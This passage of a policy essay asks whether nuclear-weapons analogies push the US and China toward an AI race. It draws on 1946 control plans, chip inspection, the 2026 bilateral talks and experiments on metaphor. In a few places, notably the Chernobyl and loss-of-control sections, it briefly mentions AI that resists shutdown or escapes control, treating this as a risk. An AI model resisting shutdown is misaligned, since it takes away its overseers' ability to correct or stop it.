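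Wildeford complains that it is unclear whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation, and he assesses it as a forecast. So far there is little public evidence for it. American companies have said openly that they want superintelligence, and China's known responses have been to copy their models, develop its own chips and talk to Washington. Covert sabotage would be hard to see, and Chinese leaders may not yet believe that superintelligence is near. But the forecast is that they would act in time, so their disbelief would be a problem for MAIM.

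### The plans of 1946

The first American proposal for controlling the bomb went much further than deterrence. In January 1946 Secretary of State Byrnes asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to lead a committee on the subject. Acheson's committee gave most of the work to five consultants under Lilienthal, who later ran the Atomic Energy Commission. Oppenheimer, one of the five, supplied much of the physics.

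The Acheson-Lilienthal report, published that March, began by doubting that inspection could work if countries kept their own nuclear plants and only promised not to make bombs. Inspectors would have to know as much as the engineers they were watching. They would also have to work out what a government intended, because the same plant could be used for power or weapons.

The consultants therefore wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the dangerous parts of the industry, including uranium mines, separation plants and the reactors that made plutonium. Countries could do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. A government that ran its own uranium mine would break the agreement whatever its stated purpose, so inspectors could look for forbidden activity without having to prove a motive. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries so that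 if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have plants of their own and some time to respond.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no great power should be able to veto them. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, before controls were in place. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific. Soviet physicists started their first reactor on Christmas Day. At the end of December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further because the Soviet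 Union could veto it in the Security Council.

Each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first. The Americans had the bomb, and the Soviet Union had a closed society that foreign inspections would have opened up. Some historians blame Baruch's changes for the failure, but Stalin had ordered a crash programme the previous August and would probably have refused the milder original too.

Some AI proposals revive the idea of a single international owner. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Member states would ban such work everywhere else, but companies could still build narrower systems. As in 1946, the ban would apply to an activity, so nobody would need to prove what a developer intended. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis did not try to show that governments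 would agree to the plan.

This would be harder to arrange than the 1946 plan. The American government owned the plants it was offering to share, whereas today it would first have to take AI laboratories from their shareholders. The line between safe and dangerous work is also less clear now, and even in 1946 it was less clear than the consultants hoped. They relied partly on "denaturing", or mixing nuclear fuel with material that would make it unsuitable for bombs, but other scientists soon warned that a determined government could get around this. Klyman and Piliero note that the safeguards on AI models are similarly easy to remove.

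Aschenbrenner's idea of offering China a deal only once America is sure to win has the same problem as the Baruch Plan. The United States already had the bomb when it made Stalin a similar offer, and he went on to build his own.

### Inspectors, uranium and chips

Guterres's suggestion of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is more modest. Countries and companies would keep their laboratories, and inspectors would check what they did there. Lilienthal's consultants thought this arrangement too weak to control the bomb, but governments eventually accepted it. They founded the IAEA in 1957 and opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the agency inspect their nuclear industries. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised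 nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

The agency's inspectors mainly compare a country's records of uranium and plutonium with what they can weigh and measure, and they use seals and cameras to watch the stores between visits. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month. Another advantage, which Klyman and Piliero stress, is that a country can run ordinary power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel. A government that starts either activity therefore gives other countries a reason to ask questions.

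The record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is mixed but better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors in the 1980s, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The nuclear powers kept most of the advantages, which helps explain why some governments resent the treaty.

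The usual objection to arms control for AI is that inspectors would have no enriched uranium to weigh. Advanced chips are the best substitute. Klyman and Piliero, who are otherwise sceptical of the nuclear comparison, accept that both technologies need scarce physical inputs, and estimate that the United States and China together have over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how inspection might work. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check whether these records matched the training runs the developer had declared. To know which chips to sample, inspectors would need to track chips from the few factories that make them.

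Setting a limit for AI would be harder than setting one for plutonium, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, so about 6,000 of them could repeat the job in 100 days. If the amount of computing required halved every eight months, about 760 chips would be enough two years later. The IAEA can keep the same figure for plutonium for decades, but an AI agency would have to lower its limit repeatedly and would eventually be inspecting universities and medium-sized companies.

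Chips also can't be divided into civilian and military grades. The same chips can train a model to design medicines or to attack a power grid, and the same model may be able to do both. Users can also be in a different country from the chips, so an inspector who counted only the chips inside China would miss those that Chinese companies use remotely. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

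Inspection is therefore most promising for very large training runs, which need tens of thousands of chips, a lot of electricity, and many months. It is much less useful once a model exists, because people can copy the file without moving any physical material that an inspector could measure. An agency would have to find a dangerous project before it finished and then persuade a government or company to stop it.

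Klyman and Piliero prefer to limit what governments do with AI. They cite the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres without limiting the number of ships. Its requirement to give notice of such manoeuvres could be adapted to AI accidents or large training runs. They also want rivals to share safety technology, as the Americans did with the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both measures could work even if neither country trusted the other enough to slow down.

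### Détente while China is behind

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) compares the present with the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. He thinks China has good reason to fear a cyberattack while its AI is weaker than America's, and that it might act first by taking control of the Taiwan Strait and with it TSMC's chip factories. China could do this without an invasion by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports, which would leave the United States to decide whether to fight over it.

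Ferguson proposes détente, like the easing of tension between Washington and Moscow in the 1970s. The United States and China would use their joint dominance of advanced AI to stop models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos from spreading, much as the nuclear powers used the Non-Proliferation Treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. American companies would make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. He also argues that the United States cannot easily afford an arms race, since it now spends more on interest than on defence.

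The most doubtful part of Ferguson's case is its timing. The Soviet Union would not limit its nuclear forces until it had caught up with the United States. Ferguson thinks China should negotiate now because it is behind, and therefore vulnerable to an American attack. But the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, and it chose to build nuclear weapons. Ferguson's reason to expect a different choice from China is that he sees less self-restraint in Washington today than under Truman. That could make China more eager for an agreement, but also less willing to believe that the United States would keep one.

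Ferguson's threshold is already out of date. He published the paper on 2 June 2026, when he thought American companies led by at least six months at the level of Mythos. By September anyone could download Zhipu's comparable model, and governments cannot recall those copies by treaty. A non-proliferation agreement would have to start with more capable models that only a few companies have, and governments would have to negotiate it faster than the companies could build and release the next ones.

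### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to launch a new dialogue between their governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials defended the idea on grounds of national interest, because they thought safety talks would give Washington useful insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. That would help a little with the visibility problem in MAIM.

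The first meeting took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments described the agreement in almost the same words, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The names differ only because of Trump's rebranding of AI: the American version calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese version calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

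Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. But The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week after Bessent's speech, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

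Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump used the trip to oppose global rules that might constrain AI. Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

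As Bessent described it, this promise covers much more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it would be hard to verify. A foreign government can't easily tell whether an officer made a decision or just took two seconds to approve a machine's recommendation. The promise also does not limit how capable either country's AI may become. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", and he wanted American companies to keep their lead.

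The nearest nuclear precedent for the incident channel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis. It helped the two governments communicate in an emergency, but they took another nine years to agree on their first limits on nuclear missiles. An AI channel could help in the same way, especially if an AI system attacked computers abroad and the victim suspected it was deliberate. It would do less to resolve the trust dilemma, since a country can report accidents promptly and still race.

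The chip controls make that dilemma worse. The Commerce Department announced them on 16 November, three days before the presidents met, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected them to test a fragile détente. The controls may be the best way to preserve the American lead, and an inspection system would also depend on knowing where the chips are. But they give China a strong reason to make its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips they could still buy with a licence because China was building up its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. If that industry catches up, inspectors will need access to Chinese chip factories as well as Taiwanese ones. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the main issue they have left to settle is tariffs.

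## Does the nuclear comparison itself tell people to race?

Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and Ferguson all reason from the history of nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner wants a crash programme, Hendrycks wants rivals to deter each other from building superintelligence, and Ferguson wants détente. If the nuclear comparison can support all three policies, it is odd how often officials who make it go straight on to talk about winning.

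Perhaps anybody who accepts that AI is like the bomb must also accept that the first country to have it wins. A weaker possibility is that the comparison suggests this conclusion without requiring it, especially to people who work on national security. Or the comparison may have very little effect, because officials who already see the world as a contest with China would want to win it anyway.

A single consistent argument that accepts the comparison and rejects the race would rule out the logical explanation. Separating the other two would take an experiment. A researcher would randomly divide officials into three groups and describe AI to each, comparing it to the bomb for one group, to a pandemic for another and to nothing for the third. The researcher would mention China to only half of each group. If the bomb comparison made officials keener to race even when the researcher had not mentioned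 China, the comparison would be at least partly responsible. If it did so only among officials who already saw China as a threat, their existing views would also be partly responsible. If those officials wanted to race whatever they had heard, the comparison would hardly matter.

### Dangerous, useful and first

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement mentioned extinction from AI and nuclear war in the same sentence. To conclude from it that people should race to build AI, a reader has to add three assumptions that the statement doesn't contain. These are that something so dangerous must be useful to its owner, that whoever gets it first keeps a large advantage, and that nobody can persuade rivals to hold back.

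Even in nuclear strategy, a weapon can be extremely dangerous without being useful. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American strategist Herman Kahn imagined a "Doomsday Machine" that would automatically destroy all human life if an enemy committed some forbidden act. Kahn thought it would frighten an enemy very effectively, but he rejected it, largely because its owner could not control it.

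Governments can also disagree about whether a dangerous weapon is worth having. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers doubted that germs, which act slowly and unpredictably, would add much to a nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme.

Even a successful nuclear attack might ruin the attacker, because smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and destroy harvests around the world, an effect known as nuclear winter. In *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue that AI is more like this uncertain, spreading disruption than the sudden destruction of an attack. They warn that treating AI like a nuclear attack could reproduce the "all-or-nothing thinking" behind some of the worst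 dangers of the arms race.

Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack were concerned with disinformation and political polarisation, which are much less severe than extinction. Their version of the nuclear comparison is still useful here because nobody obviously wins in it. The all-or-nothing reading they object to is partly their own, since the 2023 statement they begin with names pandemics as well as nuclear war.

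The lesson also depends on which years a speaker picks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some look at the first attempts to control fission, and others at deterrence, treaties or the safety rules for power plants. Hatz found that scholars often use the comparison without claiming the two technologies are very similar. They may borrow a concept such as deterrence, learn from a failure, or cite the plans of 1946 as proof that serious people once considered radical ideas.

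Hatz's sample probably makes the comparison look more peaceful than it is in Washington, because the search terms she lists include "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "atoms for peace", but not "Manhattan Project" or "arms race". This bias doesn't affect whether the comparison logically implies racing. One good argument for restraint is enough to show that it doesn't, and her review contains several.

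People can argue for restraint even from the events of 1939 to 1945. Hatz describes how the philosopher Toby Ord used Soviet spying on Los Alamos to argue against leaving AI safety research until just before powerful AI arrives. Ord expected ideas to leak even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos, so the leader would have very little time before its rivals caught up. Aschenbrenner admires the same wartime project, but the spying counts against his plan to build a long lead and use it to work on safety.

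Other writers draw moral lessons from those years. The Common Dreams article against a new Manhattan Project urges readers to abandon "the illusion that safety lies in outpacing our rivals". A later article on the same site, *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), concludes that scientists have a good deal of influence and are therefore responsible for how they use it.

Calling for a Manhattan Project goes further than comparing AI with nuclear weapons, because it recommends at least a large and urgent effort. But that effort could have a purpose other than racing. In May 2023, for example, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond called in *Politico* for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. The commission's 2024 recommendation is a call to race because its text includes the word "racing".

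Speakers can also state the limits of the comparison. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likens AI to nuclear technology "in terms of consequences rather than physics", and uses the comparison to support outside audits, incident reports and export controls. It presents this view alongside one that emphasises transformation and another that emphasises continuity.

A better argument that the nuclear comparison supports racing is that countries did race. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how the superpowers kept building weapons, although many people feared that a nuclear war could cause extinction, because each side was afraid of falling behind. The paper treats this history as a warning and argues for cooperation. An official could accept the same history and decide that the United States needs to win because the other side will race anyway. That decision rests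 on a forecast about the rival, which is the race argument's third premise, rather than on any likeness between AI and the bomb.

### How leaders use history

The nuclear comparison therefore does not entail a race, but people often draw conclusions that do not follow from a comparison. Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) studies in detail how senior officials do this. It examines how President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided to send large numbers of troops to Vietnam in 1965. Khong argued that an analogy can help leaders define a situation, judge the stakes and choose a response. It can also help them judge whether the response would work, whether it would be morally right and what could go wrong.

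Khong gave particular weight to the Korean War. Korea gave officials reason to think that American troops could save a non-communist South Vietnam, but also that China might join the war, as it had in 1950, if the United States attacked the North too heavily. He thought this helped explain why Johnson chose gradual escalation over harsher options. An official who had decided to fight and only wanted an excuse could have used Korea to justify either approach, so Johnson's choice is some evidence that the analogy influenced the decision.

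Johnson's advisers seem to have looked harder for flaws in an analogy when they disliked its lesson. George Ball, the under secretary of state, compared the American position with that of France, which had lost the battle of Dien Bien Phu in 1954 and left Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, replied with a memorandum on how America in 1965 differed from France.

Khong's list suggests that the exact phrase used about AI matters a good deal. A listener who hears "Manhattan Project" gets an answer to every question on the list: the situation is a race, the stakes are survival, and the response is a crash programme, which will work because the last one did. The programme is morally right because the enemy is worse, and the danger is starting too late. "As dangerous as nuclear war" covers only the stakes and the danger, so listeners have to find a policy elsewhere, and people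 in national security already have several policies for beating rivals.

Khong's approach also suggests testing whether an analogy influenced a policy, or only gave it a name, by looking for details that the analogy explains and other motives do not. The commission's proposal has few such details. Its priority rating resembles the one Groves obtained, but the commission did not ask for central command, secrecy or state ownership. The commissioners may simply have wanted a big push on AI and borrowed a famous name for it. Records of their private discussions might show that the analogy did influence them, as the records Khong used did for Vietnam policymakers, but nobody has published any.

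### Crime as a beast or a virus

Experiments can test a comparison's influence more directly, and the best-known ones are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. The statistics were the same for everyone, but half the students read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting it. When asked what Addison should do, 74 per cent of the "beast" group suggested enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56 per cent of the "virus" group, who more often suggested social reforms.

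A second experiment changed only one word of the report and produced nearly the same gap, 71 per cent against 54. Few participants noticed the metaphor's influence. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked participants in the first experiment which part of the report had mattered most, only 3 per cent pointed to the metaphor, and the great majority chose the statistics. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), by the same researchers, found that the effect persisted when people chose from a list of policies.

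The metaphor influenced answers only when it described the problem and came early in the report. When participants supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without either metaphor, the two groups gave almost identical answers. In another version, putting the metaphor in the last sentence made no difference to what participants wanted to investigate. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that people use a metaphor to organise what they read afterwards. If that is right, an official who hears about a Manhattan Project before learning anything else about AGI would be more influenced by the comparison than one who already knows the subject.

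Other researchers have had trouble replicating these results. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) ran four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 people, and added a group that read that crime was simply a "problem". On a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 means both of a person's preferred policies involved enforcement, the largest experiment gave averages of 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". The differences were not statistically significant, and "beast" had the lowest average, the opposite of what Thibodeau and Boroditsky would have predicted.

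Steen and colleagues did find that reading about crime changed people's opinions. In the two experiments that measured opinions beforehand, the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 and from 0.75 to 1.15, whichever word people had read. Similarly, a frightening briefing about AI might make officials want a large government response even if nobody mentioned the bomb. If someone did mention it, observers could mistake the effect of the fear for an effect of the comparison.

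Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the listed policies differently. Earlier participants had rated neighbourhood watch schemes 59 on a scale from 0 (social reform) to 100 (enforcement), but by 2014 the rating had fallen to 37. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified this policy, the effect reappeared in a new experiment with 526 people and in the largest of Steen and colleagues' experiments.

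Changing a classification after a failed replication gives researchers more chances to find what they expected. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's other new experiment is more convincing because it avoids this problem. They offered 521 people only two policies, police patrols or education, and again found that the metaphor made a difference. Experiments on other topics generally suggest that metaphors make messages slightly more persuasive, though the results vary widely.

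It seems safest to expect a small effect for AI too. But the Manhattan Project is a real event that officials may have studied, so it could influence them more than a word like "beast", or less if they also know how the project differed from AI. None of the participants in the crime experiments made a decision with real consequences, and most were students or people earning a dollar or two online.

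### Experiments about AI and rivalry

The closest published experiment on AI is in Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial intelligence* (2019), in the chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. They surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 American adults and told all of them that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. They randomly assigned participants to read either nothing further or one of three short news articles.

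One article quoted a senior American security official and argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The last gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Participants then said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this worsened the race, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

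The Musk article reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. The other articles, including the one that argued for staying ahead of China, made little difference. The participants had just heard that a race was under way, so this is some evidence that warnings of catastrophe do not automatically make people want to race.

This is fairly weak evidence, though. The Hawking article warned of the same war and had no clear effect, so the result may be partly due to Musk or to chance. With three articles and two questions, the experiment made six comparisons. If none of the articles had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least one would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Zhang and Dafoe also did not compare AI with nuclear weapons or warn participants about losing control of AI. Every participant heard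 about the arms race, so the experiment cannot show what people would have concluded without a rival in mind.

A more recent survey suggests that some people do treat danger as a sign of power. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) examined opinion in nine countries and found that people who saw greater risks in AI were more likely to support military AI. The researchers had predicted the opposite before collecting their data. They suggest that some respondents may worry about AI because they think it is powerful, and so want their own country to have it. If so, these people went from "dangerous" to "useful" without being prompted. But the finding is a correlation, and general anxiety about the world could make people both fear AI and favour stronger armed forces.

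Other surveys found less support for a race. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people in seven countries judged sets of AI rules with randomly varied features. On average they favoured safety over innovation and international rules over national ones, and the preference for international rules was stronger for military AI than for AI in policing or the workplace. In an April 2026 survey reported in Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most of 2,702 registered American voters preferred stricter regulation, even when the question mentioned possibly losing the lead to China.

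Americans who want strict rules may still care about the lead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43 per cent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI. Three times as many respondents said China was ahead as said the United States was. Zhang and Dafoe found similarly mixed views seven years earlier. On average, participants weakly agreed with both military investment and cooperation, and many did not think the two ruled each other out, though only 29 per cent of those who favoured cooperation also favoured more military investment.

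No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned officials to hear the nuclear comparison, so nobody knows whether it makes them more willing to race. The closest evidence comes from RAND's exercises on the arrival of an AGI, where participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. This fits the idea that people favor racing because of beliefs they already hold, but the exercises did not randomly assign those beliefs, and the comparison could have helped form them years earlier.

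### Race talk that leaves out the bomb

Many people who do not use the nuclear comparison still talk constantly about racing, which suggests that the comparison is not the main source of the urge to race. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and an essay in which Meta's Mark Zuckerberg favours measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Neither man mentions a bomb in the quoted words. In 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but he mentioned nuclear technology only as an example of know-how that Russia shared with other countries.

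Well before the commission's report, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI as a race could do harm even if nobody was racing. They argued that it might encourage developers to neglect safety and make cooperation harder. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors as evidence that the story of a race has taken hold in the United States. The paper's subtitle calls technology actors "power brokers" in that race, and some of the people telling the story also sell AI.

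Several other writers think talk of a race changes policy. Abiri argues that it makes each power reluctant to accept binding limits, for fear that the limits will restrain that power more than its rival. Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, writes that the language of a race is changing how officials, companies and the public in both countries understand their relationship. Both claims are plausible, but they concern the word "race", which encourages competition much more directly than a comparison with the bomb does.

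Gibbons gives the nuclear comparison a larger role. In her view, it has won out over all other comparisons and now appears throughout government statements and media coverage. The subtitle of her article describes nuclear analogies as "steering AI policy off course". Her examples, which include the commission's recommendation and Wright's "Manhattan Project 2", show that the phrase is popular, but officials who had decided to race for other reasons would probably use it too.

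Gibbons takes nuclear weapons as a lesson in the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person, not as a reason to race. She notes that members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to launch nuclear weapons first.

Officials themselves also tend to add the message about winning. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a Department of Energy social media post: "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN". The writer may have concluded the second half from the first, or the department may have wanted to send that message anyway. The timing doesn't settle whether the comparison leads to talk of winning, either. Putin's remark came long before the Manhattan Project became a common comparison for AI, but Elon Musk had already said in 2014 that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

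On this evidence, rivalry with China explains more of the race talk than the nuclear comparison does, since the rivalry produces such talk even without the comparison. The comparison may still strengthen that talk by making the stakes sound absolute and a crash programme sound familiar.

### Apollo, Sputnik, electricity and pandemics

Speakers who want to avoid suggesting a race can choose from many other analogies, though several of the popular ones encourage a race at least as strongly as the bomb does. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on law and AI, collected 55 analogies for AI in a 2023 review, *AI is Like…*, and discussed how the choice among them can affect regulation. Hatz cites his work for comparisons to the invention of fire, climate change and first contact with aliens.

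The most obvious example is Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, recall that within days of DeepSeek releasing its model in January 2025, the Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". The phrase normally means that a rival has just done something first and the country must respond, whereas a Manhattan Project comparison leaves open who is ahead.

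The Apollo programme, which Kuiken and the White House have both used as a model, also had a rival, and its goal was even clearer than the Manhattan Project's. But winning the race to the Moon brought prestige and some useful technology, not power over the loser. President Kennedy even suggested a joint expedition with the Soviet Union in a September 1963 speech to the United Nations. Apollo is a good comparison for an expensive public project, but not for a technology that might endanger people who had no part in building it.

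Electricity has no finish line, so someone who compares AI with it will probably think about how quickly factories, hospitals and offices can adopt AI, which is close to how Luong and Chan describe Chinese policy. Countries can compete over adoption too, but being a few months behind would matter much less. The drawback for anybody worried about extinction is that the comparison removes much of the reason to race by leaving out most of the danger, since electricity has never threatened to cause extinction.

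Comparing AI to a pandemic still presents it as dangerous, but nobody owns a pandemic or could win by having one. Pandemics can still lead to crash programmes. When Trump announced Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop COVID-19 vaccines, in May 2020, he called it unlike anything the country had seen "since the Manhattan Project". Governments then competed for doses, but they were racing for a defence, and a country that got a vaccine first did not make the disease more dangerous for everyone else. A pandemic comparison could support a similar effort on AI safety, which is roughly what Hammond wanted, but it gives no reason to be the first to build dangerous AI.

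Nuclear history also contains a comparison of this kind. In April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine lost control of a reactor during a safety test. The explosion killed workers at the plant and spread radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet Union owned the reactor and suffered most from the accident. The parallel with AI is incomplete, because a reactor does not resist attempts to shut it down, but comparing AI to Chernobyl is unlikely to encourage anyone to race.

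### Making the danger explicit

A speaker who wants to warn about losing control of AI can say directly that "we might build this first and be unable to control it." Saying only that "AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons" leaves listeners free to imagine owning the weapon. Rendall and colleagues similarly present loss of control as a danger that past arms races did not have.

Explicit warnings can fail too. Kuiken answered a direct question about losing control by expressing a preference for American ownership. Another listener might reason as Aschenbrenner did, accepting that control is difficult but concluding that the most careful country should build AGI before a careless one does. So a speaker would also have to explain why being ahead might not provide enough time for safety, or why racing could make everyone less careful.

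Many of Zhang and Dafoe's participants did not treat military investment and cooperation with China as alternatives, but those who read the Musk article were more likely to. Zhang and Dafoe suggested testing longer articles or videos that explain how military investment could make cooperation less likely. A warning about AGI could also explain a similar trade-off, for example that a secret national programme might persuade China to start its own.

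Nobody appears to have tested whether mentioning loss of control makes officials less inclined to race. A simple test would give four groups of officials the same briefing on AGI, with or without the nuclear comparison and with or without a sentence about losing control. If the comparison alone moved opinion from 54 to 71 per cent, as a single word did among Thibodeau and Boroditsky's readers, a study with about 125 officials in each group, or 500 in all, would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between two groups. If it moved opinion only from 50 to 55 per cent, the same chance would require about 1,560 in each group, or more than 6,000 in all. A researcher could probably recruit 500 officials from staff colleges and congressional offices, but a study of that size would miss most of the modest effects one would expect from other research on metaphors.
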